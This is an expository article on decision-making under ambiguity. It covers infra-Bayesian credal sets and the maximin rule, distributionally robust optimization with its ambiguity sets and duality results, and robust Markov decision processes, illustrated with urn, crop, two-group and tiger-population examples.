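# Robust reinforcement learning, distributionally robust optimization and infra-Bayesianism

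## What does it mean to plan for the worst case over a set of probabilities?

In standard decision theory, an agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to uses one probability distribution over the possible states of the world and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Robust reinforcement learning, distributionally robust optimization and infra-Bayesianism replace that distribution with a set of distributions. The agent then ranks each action by its expected payoff under whichever distribution in the set makes that payoff lowest.

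Distributionally robust optimization, surveyed in Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), mostly applies the rule to a single decision, such as how much stock to order when the seller is unsure of the probability distribution of demand. Robust reinforcement learning applies it to agents that act over many steps and may face conditions after training that differ from those they trained on. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this case. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began in 2020 as a theory of agents for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend), applies the rule to agents whose hypotheses cannot include the true world.

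### One prior, and a truth outside it

A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, a distribution $\zeta$ over states $b$ that it cannot observe directly. Given a reward $r(a,b)$ for taking action $a$ in state $b$, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\zeta}\,[r(a,b)].$$

As observations come in, the agent shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. Its predictions come to match what happens if the true environment had positive weight at the start, however small, a condition learning theorists call realizability. Under nonrealizability, none of the agent's precise hypotheses is the true environment.

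Sometimes this does little harm. For example, an agent might predict coin flips by assuming that they are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin actually alternates strictly between heads and tails, the estimate settles near one half. The agent misses the pattern, but this is the best approximation its hypotheses allow.

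Now suppose the coin produces runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After fifteen flips the agent has seen ten tails and puts the probability of another at 11/17, about 65 percent, but the next sixteen flips are heads. The agent then puts the probability of another head at 22/33, and the next thirty-two flips are tails. Someone who offers bets only at the end of each run can sell the agent a ticket for 59 dollars that pays 100 dollars if the run continues, and will never have to pay out. The estimate never settles, however much data the agent sees, because no hypothesis in its prior describes such a coin.

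Adding the doubling pattern to the prior would be enough for a coin. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this kind of fix would not be enough for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states and the world's computational complexity is far beyond the agent's.

An older objection to using a single prior applies even when the list of possible states is complete. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) enter the medical details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators and get estimates of his ten-year risk of heart disease ranging from 25 to 53 percent. A Bayesian would say he should still settle on one number, because Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice require him to act as if he had one. Gilboa and Marinacci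 answer that the axioms don't determine which number, so important decisions would rest on an arbitrary choice. Uncertainty for which an agent has no grounds to assign a single probability is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set $\kappa$ is a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. The lower expectation of a quantity $f$ is its smallest expected value over the set,

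$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\kappa}[f] = \min_{\nu\in\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[f],$$

and the maximin rule, in the form that Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives it, chooses the action with the highest lower expectation of reward:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{\nu\in\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\,[r(a,b)].$$

If $\kappa$ has only one member, this is the Bayesian rule again. Economists know the maximin rule from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, and statisticians know related ideas from Peter Walley and, before him, Abraham Wald. Optimizers usually count losses instead of rewards, so the same rule appears in Kuhn and colleagues with the signs reversed,

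$$\inf_{x}\ \sup_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}\,[\ell(x,Z)],$$

where $x$ is the decision, $Z$ the uncertain quantity, $\ell$ the loss, and $\mathcal{P}$ goes by the name of ambiguity set. (Infra-Bayesian theory in full generality fills its sets not with plain distributions but with a-measures, each a scaled distribution plus a constant, which it needs for updating.)

Requiring the set to be closed and convex doesn't change the agent's decisions, because any set of distributions yields the same decisions as its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. Suppose an agent thinks that the share of red balls in an urn is either 0.4 or 0.6. The expected payoff of a bet under any mixture of those two distributions is a weighted average of its expected payoffs under each, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Adding every share between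 0.4 and 0.6 therefore leaves every lower expectation unchanged. Adding the set's limit points also leaves lower expectations unchanged, and it ensures that the minimum exists.

Under nonrealizability, a set of distributions lets the agent describe part of the world correctly without making claims about the rest. A hypothesis such as "every odd-numbered flip is heads" corresponds to the set of all distributions over flip sequences that satisfy it, whatever they imply about the even-numbered flips. This short statement can be true of a process that the agent could never describe in full. The drawback is that the agent assumes the worst about everything the hypothesis leaves open. An agent whose set contained every possible sequence of flips would refuse the 59-dollar ticket, but also every good bet on the coin.

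### The two urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows how the rule can produce preferences that no single prior can. In Kosoy's version, the first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn is a given colour, and subjects say what each bet is worth to them. They tend to value the red and black bets on each urn equally, but to value either bet on the unknown urn less than either bet on the known one.

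No prior fits those answers. If the agent gives red a probability of $q$ in the unknown urn, the bet on red is worth $100q$ dollars and the bet on black $100(1-q)$. These add up to 100 for any $q$, so at least one of the bets is worth at least as much as the 50 dollars a bet on the known urn is worth. With a credal set, the two values need not add up to 100, because the agent values each bet at its own worst case. If the share of red may be anything in $[0.4, 0.6]$, the worst case is 0.4 for the bet on red and 0.6 for the bet on black. Each bet is then worth 40 dollars, while a bet on the known urn is worth 50.

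| Belief about the share of red in the unknown urn | Value of bet on red | Value of bet on black | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior, 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Single prior, 0.4 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Credal set [0.4, 0.6] | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Credal set [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row leads to a standard objection. Someone who knows nothing about the urn might seem obliged to use the full interval, and would then rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball in a hundred than on either colour from the unknown urn. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, calls such caution extreme. He answers that the set need not match the bare evidence, and that an agent who uses $[0.4, 0.6]$ avoids the absurd preference. But it is then unclear whether the narrower interval means that the agent believes lopsided urns are unlikely or that the agent minds the uncertainty less. The maximin rule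 does not separate the two, because, as Hill reports, for two agents with the same utilities, being more averse to uncertainty amounts to having the larger set. Choosing the size of the set for a system built on this rule is therefore partly a choice about how cautious the system should be.

Ellsberg's experiment is better evidence that the rule is coherent and distinct from Bayesian choice than that a machine ought to follow it. Kuhn and colleagues support the rule with findings from psychology and neuroscience that many people dislike unknown odds, but a Bayesian can accept these findings and still call the dislike a mistake. The dislike is also not universal. Hill notes that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two.

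### Tossing a coin, and playing against nature

Suppose the agent has a free ticket for the unknown urn and names a colour. Naming red is worth 40 dollars in the worst case, and so is naming black. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide, it wins with probability $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$ whatever the urn holds, so the ticket is worth 50 dollars. A Bayesian never gains from such a toss, because the average of two expected payoffs cannot exceed the larger one. The maximin agent gains because red and black have different worst cases, and tossing the coin hedges between them. The toss helps only if the contents of the urn do not depend on how the coin lands.

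Written with randomised choices, the rule has the form of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent chooses a distribution $x$ over actions, and an imagined opponent, nature, chooses $\nu$ from the credal set so as to make the agent's expected reward as small as possible. (Infra-Bayesian texts call the opponent Murphy.) For finitely many actions and states, the minimax theorem of game theory says that the order of the moves does not matter:

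$$\max_{x}\min_{\nu\in\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim x,\,b\sim\nu}[r(a,b)] \;=\; \min_{\nu\in\kappa}\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim x,\,b\sim\nu}[r(a,b)].$$

The right-hand side is what a Bayesian would expect to earn under the least favourable prior in the set. For the free ticket, that prior is $q = 0.5$, and both sides equal 50.

In any one decision problem, a maximin agent resembles a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior, but that prior changes with the problem. The probability of red is 0.4 when the agent prices a bet on red and 0.6 when it prices a bet on black, which is why no single prior reproduces the two-urn pattern.

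Kosoy writes that nature here is only a mathematical expression of aversion to the Knightian part of the uncertainty, whereas the opponent in an ordinary game is an actual agent or algorithm. An agent that follows the rule can know that nobody filled the urn to make the bettor lose and still want a guarantee that holds for every distribution in its set. The guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside the set, because nature can pick only from within it.

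### Decisions over time, and regret

Robust reinforcement learning usually models repeated choice as a Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines this by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each transition, an initial distribution, and transition probabilities $P(s,a)$, which give the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

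A policy is the agent's complete rule for acting. In general it maps the whole history so far to an action, or to a distribution over actions; a stationary policy looks only at the current state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead gets the weight $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its face value. The agent's objective $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy $\pi$ and transition probabilities $P$. In a robust Markov decision process the agent knows only that $P$ lies in some set $\mathcal{P}$, and it solves

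$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

One of Grand-Clément's examples adapts the coin toss to this setting. From a start state, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which is which. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives none, and both lead back to the start. A stationary policy that always takes the same action may never receive a reward. The best stationary policy picks each action with probability one half, which guarantees half of the attainable reward in expectation, $\tfrac12\,\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 2.4 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

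Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what it could have earned had it known its environment. It leads to a different cautious rule, which is easy to confuse with maximin. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest shortfall from the best policy for each possible environment is smallest. Take a farmer who must choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be dry or wet:

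| | Dry year | Wet year | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy crop | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Thirsty crop | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Maximin picks the hardy crop because its worst payoff is higher than the thirsty crop's 2. Minimax regret picks the thirsty crop because it falls short of the best choice for the year by at most 1, while the hardy crop can fall short by 7.

Minimax regret looks like the more sensible rule on these numbers, but its choice can, awkwardly, depend on an option that the farmer does not take. If he could also plant a third crop that yields 12 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, the largest regrets would become 9 for the hardy crop, 10 for the thirsty crop and 10 for the third crop, so he would switch from the thirsty crop to the hardy one. Maximin picks the hardy crop with or without the third option.

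Infra-Bayesian learning theory gives "regret" another meaning. Appel and Kosoy compare a learner's reward with the best worst-case reward it could have guaranteed had it known the true set, not with the best reward available in the environment it met. If the farmer with two crops plants the hardy one and the year turns out wet, he has no regret in their sense, even though the other crop would have yielded 10 instead of 3.

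## How does distributionally robust optimization choose its set and solve for the worst case?

Ordinary training in machine learning picks the model with the lowest average loss on a sample. With observations $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and model parameters $x$, it solves

$$\min_{x}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(x,z_i) \;=\; \min_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[\ell(x,Z)],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{P}}$, the empirical distribution, gives each observation the weight $1/N$. Distributionally robust optimization replaces this average with the worst case over an ambiguity set, $\max_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(x,Z)]$, and modellers often draw the set around $\hat{\mathbb{P}}$ as the nominal model.

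The plain average loss on a sample can be unreliable for two reasons. The model that does best on one sample does so partly because of chance features of that sample, so its loss on new data tends to be higher (statisticians call this overfitting, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse). The new data may also come from a different mix of cases.

For example, a population might have two groups, with group 2 making up 10 percent of the data. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on group 1 and 0.9 on group 2, while model B has losses of 0.25 and 0.4. If group 2's share is $q$, A's expected loss is $0.1+0.8q$ and B's is $0.25+0.15q$.

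| Share of group 2 | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.265 |
| 23% | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Average-loss training picks A. If the set contains every share from 10 to 50 percent, the worst case for both models is 50 percent, and the robust choice is B. The robust choice switches from A to B when the largest share in the set passes about 23 percent. B's loss is 0.085 higher than A's if the share stays at 10 percent and 0.175 lower if it reaches 50, so whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which shares the modeller puts into the set.

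### What each kind of set lets nature do

Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. A moment set contains every distribution with the given moments, so it can be very broad. If the seller knows only that demand is never negative and averages 20 units, the probability that it reaches 100 can be as high as 20 percent. In the distribution that reaches this bound, demand is exactly 100 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise. The set includes this distribution even if the seller has never seen either figure. Real demand seldom looks like that, and one remedy is to admit only distributions with a single peak.

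A divergence ball contains every distribution within a radius $r$ of the nominal one. For finitely many outcomes with nominal probabilities $\hat p_i$, the two most common measures are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i},\qquad \chi^2(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})=\sum_i \frac{(p_i-\hat p_i)^2}{\hat p_i}.$$

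Both become infinite if $\mathbb{P}$ gives weight to an outcome with $\hat p_i=0$. Around an empirical distribution, nature can therefore reweight the observed outcomes but cannot put weight on unseen ones. Reversing the arguments gives the constraint $\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbb{P}},\mathbb{P})\le r$, which defines what Kuhn and colleagues call a likelihood set. Nature may then put weight on unseen outcomes, but must leave some weight on every observed one.

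The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, where movement is weight multiplied by distance. Moving 1 percent of the weight by 10 units counts the same as moving all of it by 0.1. A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ can therefore include distributions that put weight where the sample has no observations. The modeller has to choose how to measure distance between observations, which is easy for demand in units but much harder for photographs. A stricter variant limits how far each observation can move. It is closely related to adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to mislead it.

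Finally, the modeller may know several distributions, one per group, but not their proportions. A mixture set contains all their weighted averages. As with the mixtures of urns earlier, the worst case for any fixed decision is one of the component distributions, a fact that *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses in matching a fund's investments to its future payments. With the two groups, nature would put everything on group 2 unless the modeller capped its share. (In machine learning this approach goes by the name of group DRO.)

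| Set | What nature may do | Weight on outcomes absent from the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed moments | Choose any distribution with those moments | Yes |
| KL or chi-squared ball around the sample | Reweight the observations | No |
| Likelihood ball around the sample | Reweight, and add new outcomes | Yes |
| Wasserstein ball around the sample | Move observations at a cost | Yes |
| Mixture of known groups | Change the proportions of the groups | Only where a group's distribution already has some |

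*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) argues that a good set should allow outcomes that the nominal distribution doesn't cover, while containing only realistic distributions. A KL ball around a sample doesn't allow new outcomes, and a moment set often includes unrealistic distributions. But some problems don't call for new outcomes. When the only uncertainty is about the proportions of two well-measured groups, allowing new outcomes would make the decision more cautious for no reason.

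### From a search over distributions to a search over one number

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many probability distributions. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still calls this the central difficulty of its problem. Researchers usually handle it with duality, which replaces the maximum over distributions with a minimum over a few numbers.

In the demand example, the line $z/100$ is never below the function that is 1 when demand reaches 100 and 0 otherwise, for any non-negative demand $z$. The probability of reaching 100 is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}[Z]/100=0.2$ under every distribution in the set. Nature's two-point distribution attains 0.2, so this bound is the exact maximum.

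For the KL ball, the bound comes from a formula of Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan. It implies that for every distribution $\mathbb{P}$ and every number $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell]\ \le\ \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

Inside the ball the divergence is at most $r$, so $r$ can take its place on the right. The bound then no longer mentions $\mathbb{P}$, and the best value of $\lambda$ gives

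$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})\le r}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

To see why this is an equality, take the distribution that multiplies each nominal weight by the exponential of its loss and rescales the total to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{\hat p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j \hat p_j\,e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

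Substituting it into the inequality makes the two sides equal. As $\lambda$ falls, the weights shift towards the highest losses and the divergence from $\hat{\mathbb{P}}$ grows. The bound is exact at the value of $\lambda$ where the divergence equals $r$. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) finds the same exponential form, with a single multiplier fixed by the radius, when comparing random outcomes. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) uses the form for the reverse problem of finding the distribution with a given mean that is closest to a reference distribution.

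In the two-group example, nature can raise group 2's share from 10 to 50 percent if the KL radius is about 0.511. For model A the matching $\lambda$ is 0.364. The losses differ by 0.8, so the exponential multiplies the odds of group 2 against group 1 by $e^{0.8/0.364}\approx 9$ and turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. The dual formula gives $0.186+0.314=0.5$, the worst-case loss in the table. A radius of 0.072 is enough to reach the 23 percent at which the choice flips. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) shows that the divergence from a distribution $q$ never exceeds $\log(1/\min_s q_s)$. In this example the bound is $\log 10\approx 2.3$, and any larger radius changes nothing because nature can already put all the weight on group 2.

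For training, the searches over $\lambda$ and $x$ merge into one minimisation, which is convex whenever the loss is convex in $x$. The formula also shows that the worst-case distribution gives more weight to examples with high loss, which is a weakness because the loss may come from a wrong label rather than a neglected group. Robust statistics, where the term "distributional robustness" originated, has the opposite aim of limiting the influence of outliers. Kuhn and colleagues report that many of its estimators can be derived by optimising for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst.

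The Wasserstein ball has a similar dual. For transport costs proportional to a distance $d$, and under mild conditions on the loss,

$$\max_{W_1(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})\le r}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(Z)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}\big[\sup_{z}\,\ell(z)-\lambda\, d(z,\hat Z)\big]\Big\}.$$

Now $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each observation $\hat Z$, the inner problem is to find the point $z$ that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance from $\hat Z$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), turned problems of this kind into finite convex programs for suitable losses. If the loss has many local maxima, the inner problem can be hard to solve. The KL dual avoids this search because it needs only the losses on the data.

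### How large should the set be?

Suppose the modeller builds the set from data so that it contains the true distribution with probability 95 percent. Then, with at least that probability, the true expected loss of the chosen decision is no higher than its computed worst case. The bound holds for all decisions at once, including one picked after looking at the data. The average loss over the training sample gives no such guarantee. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye showed how to size a moment set this way by allowing for errors in the estimated mean and covariance.

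For the two groups, a likelihood set contains exactly the shares that pass a standard goodness-of-fit test, the G-test. At the 95 percent level its radius is about $1.92/N$. If 2 out of 20 observations belong to group 2, the set reaches a share of about 28 percent, and B has the lower worst case (0.292 against 0.322). If 10 out of 100 do, the set stops at about 17 percent and A wins (0.235 against 0.275). The switch comes at about 33 observations. (With only two observations from group 2 the test is a rough approximation, so these figures are illustrative.)

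This reasoning fails for divergence balls when the outcomes are continuous. A sample is a finite list of points, and a continuous distribution gives every single point probability zero, so the KL divergence between them is infinite in either order and no KL ball around the sample contains the true distribution. The worst case can still bound the true expected loss. Henry Lam proved that likelihood sets whose radius shrinks like $1/N$ give, for large samples, the least conservative upper bound at a fixed error probability. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead fix the radius at $r$. The probability that the bound fails then falls like $e^{-rN}$, and asymptotically no less conservative bound achieves that rate.

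A Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous true distribution, but the amount of data needed to keep the ball small grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For data spread over a region of $d>2$ dimensions, the typical distance between a sample of size $N$ and the true distribution shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$, so halving the radius in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data. Insisting that the ball contain the true distribution may therefore lead to a very cautious decision. In one portfolio problem that Kuhn and colleagues describe, the best choice as the radius grows without limit is to split the money equally among all the assets, whatever the data.

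These rules guard only against sampling error. As $N$ grows, the radius can shrink to zero, and the robust problem becomes ordinary training. In the example, A wins from about the 34th observation onwards if group 2 still makes up 10 percent of observations. Someone who fears that group 2 will make up half of next year's cases has to base a 50 percent cap on knowledge of how the population might change, because this year's counts cannot justify it.

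### When robustness equals a penalty

For some sets the worst case has a closed form that statisticians already knew. In a chi-squared ball of radius $r$, every distribution satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[\ell]+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[\ell]}.$$

Nature attains the bound by multiplying each weight by $1+\sqrt{r/\mathrm{Var}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[\ell]}\,(\ell_i-\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathbb{P}}}[\ell])$, provided that none of these factors is negative. Robust training then minimises the average loss plus $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation. The standard deviation of the losses is 0.24 for model A and 0.045 for model B. Raising group 2's share to 50 percent requires a chi-squared radius of 1.78, whose square root is 1.33, and the formula gives the same worst-case losses as before, $0.18+1.33\times0.24=0.5$ for A and $0.265+1.33\times0.045=0.325$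 for B. If the radius is $3.84/N$, the penalty is 1.96 standard errors, so the robust objective is the upper end of a standard 95 percent confidence interval.

Once the radius is so large that some factors would turn negative, the equality fails and the two objectives can rank models differently. A standard-deviation penalty can penalize unusually low losses on a few cases, because they also increase the spread. The worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions never rises when a loss falls.

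The Wasserstein ball leads to a penalty on slope. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then moving weight at a total cost of $r$ raises the expected loss by at most $rL$. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label $y=\pm1$ from features $u$, makes this bound exact when nature can move the features anywhere but cannot change the labels:

$$\max_{W_1(\mathbb{P},\hat{\mathbb{P}})\le r}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}\big[\log(1+e^{-y\langle w,u\rangle})\big]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle w,u_i\rangle}\big)+r\,\|w\|_*.$$

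Here $w$ is the vector of model weights, and $\|w\|_*$ is its size in the norm dual to the one that measures distance between features. Strictly, the maximum is a limit, approached as a smaller and smaller fraction of the data is moved further and further away. Soroosh Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved in 2015 that the formula is exact, and later work extended the result to many other linear models.

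Practitioners add such penalties, called regularisers, to prevent overfitting. Kuhn and colleagues say the equivalence helps explain why regularisers work so well. It also means that, for these combinations of loss and set, robust training yields exactly the model that the penalty would have produced. The robust formulation adds a guarantee and gives the size of the penalty a meaning. However, most people who worry about new conditions don't have in mind a tiny fraction of the data moving very far. Where the set describes a more specific danger, the robust problem can differ from the usual penalties. For example, a penalty on the size of the weights would not distinguish model A from model B by how their losses are split between the two groups.

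### A single decision and a set from outside

The modeller chooses $x$ once, before learning $Z$. Kuhn and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for problems with several stages. The set $\mathcal{P}$ is also the same for every $x$, so choosing model B cannot change who belongs to the population. This assumption is reasonable for a seller too small to affect demand, but less so for a bank whose lending rule changes who applies for loans.

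The modeller supplies the set, including the groups, the distance and the radius. If nobody recorded which cases belong to group 2, the modeller cannot build a mixture set over the two groups, and a KL ball will put more weight on whichever cases have high losses. The modeller uses data only once, to estimate the nominal distribution and set the radius, and the method does not use observations that arrive after the decision. With a sequence of decisions, the modeller must also specify whether the worst-case distribution is fixed at the start or can change at every step.

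## How does a robust Markov decision process plan over many steps?

Dynamic programming finds the best policy for a Markov decision process when the transition probabilities are known. It assigns each state a value, the discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts optimally, and computes that value from the values of the states that may follow. Robust planning keeps this method and adds a worst-case choice of transition probabilities at every step. Iyengar (2005) and a paper by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui from the same year gave the theory its present form, though work on the problem goes back to the early 1970s.

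The original motive for robust Markov decision processes was estimation error. Garud Iyengar points out in his 2002 manuscript *Robust dynamic programming* that planners usually estimate transition probabilities from past records and then treat the estimates as exact, although the resulting policy can be very sensitive to errors in them. Ou and Bi add in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) that such errors do more damage over many steps than in a single decision, because the planner relies on the same wrong estimates throughout the planning period.

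### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose each state $s$ and action $a$ has its own ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ of distributions over the next state $s'$. The robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

For each action, nature picks the distribution that minimises the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The agent then takes the action for which this minimum is highest. If every set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

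*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) calls nature's choice here a local optimisation problem because it involves one state and one action at a time. Iyengar's proof shows why solving these local problems is enough. Suppose two steps remain. Nature's choice at the first step affects which state comes next, but it does not restrict what nature can choose at the second step. Minimising over both choices together therefore gives the same result as finding the second step's minimum in every possible next state and then minimising over the first choice. Repeating this argument one step at a time gives the Bellman equation for any number of steps.

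The argument assumes that nature's first choice doesn't restrict its second. This property, called rectangularity, holds by construction when each state-action pair has its own uncertainty set.

### An endangered tiger population

In one example, a tiger population is either extant or extinct. If its managers protect it, the chance that it dies out in a given year is 0.06. If they do nothing, they know only that the chance lies between 0.08 and 0.2. The following values are hypothetical: a loss of 1 for each year the population is extinct, a loss of 0.2 for each year of protection, and a discount factor of 0.9. Because the managers face losses rather than rewards, nature maximises and they minimise.

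Extinction is permanent and costs 1 a year, which adds up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$. If the managers always protect the population, the total expected loss $L$ satisfies

$$L=0.2+0.9\,(0.06\times 10+0.94\,L),$$

which gives $L=4.81$. If they never do anything and the yearly chance of extinction is $p$, then $L=0.9\,(10p+(1-p)L)$, so $L=9p/(0.1+0.9p)$.

| Yearly chance of extinction if managers do nothing | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from managing |
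|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 4.19 | 4.81 |
| 0.103 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| 0.2 | 6.43 | 4.81 |

A planner who trusts the figure of 0.08 does nothing. The robust planner compares 4.81 for managing the population with the worst case of 6.43 for doing nothing, and so manages it. This choice is worse by 0.62 if the true figure is 0.08 and better by 1.62 if it is 0.2. Managing is better above about 0.103, which covers most of the interval, but a planner following the maximin rule would still manage the population even if they thought 0.2 very unlikely.

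Nature could pick a different probability every year, but it would gain nothing, because 0.2 is the worst choice each year. Iyengar proves that the worst-case value of any stationary policy is the same whether nature may change its choice at each visit to a state or must keep to one choice throughout.

### Value iteration, step by step

The Bellman equation has the unknown values on both sides. Robust value iteration solves it by repeated substitution:

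1. Start with any guess for the value of each state, such as zero.
2. For each state and action, find nature's worst distribution given the current guesses.
3. Replace each state's value by the worst-case value of its best action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change, then choose in each state the action that came out best.

In the tiger example, the loss from extinction is known to be 10, so we only need to guess the loss in the extant state. With a starting guess of 0, the first round gives a loss of 0.74 for managing and 1.8 for doing nothing under nature's choice of 0.2. The new guess is the smaller loss, 0.74. The second round gives 1.37 and 2.33, so the guess becomes 1.37, and the third raises it to 1.90. After 37 rounds the guess is within 0.01 of the true value, and managing has had the smaller loss in every round.

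The process converges because each round shrinks the error. Suppose two sets of guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state. Under any one distribution, the expected values of the next state also differ by at most $d$, and discounting reduces this to $\gamma d$. Since the value of every option nature can choose shifts by at most $\gamma d$, so does the lowest of them, and so does the value of the agent's best action. Each round therefore reduces the largest gap to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. So only one set of values solves the equation, and the guesses approach it from any starting point. At $\gamma=0.9$, 22 rounds cut the largest error to less than a tenth of its initial size.

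A small error in the values can become a larger loss in the policy. According to Grand-Clément, if the values are within $\epsilon$ of the solution, the policy read off from them falls short of the best guarantee by at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $18\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

### Finding nature's worst distribution

Only step 2 is missing from ordinary value iteration, and its difficulty depends on the shape of the set. If the planner knows a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each next state, nature first gives every state its lower limit. It then assigns the remaining probability from the worst state to the best, filling each to its upper limit before moving on. With only two next states, as for the tigers, nature picks an endpoint.

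For a KL ball around an estimated distribution, the dual formula from single decisions applies with the signs reversed, so nature's choice of the worst distribution again reduces to a search over one number. Iyengar, who credits the result to Nilim and El Ghaoui, shows that this search takes only a logarithmic factor longer than computing an ordinary expectation. But that factor applies to every state and action in every round. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), evaluating the robust Bellman equation can still take too much computation in practice.

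Iyengar sets the radius from the number of observations $n$ of each state and action. With two possible next states, the radius for 95 percent confidence is again about $1.92/n$. Suppose the managers have seen 2 extinctions in 25 years at comparable sites where nothing was done, so the estimated rate is 0.08. The confidence set includes rates up to about 0.205, so they should manage. If extinctions continued at the same rate, they would need roughly 590 observed years before the upper end fell below 0.103 and doing nothing became the robust choice.

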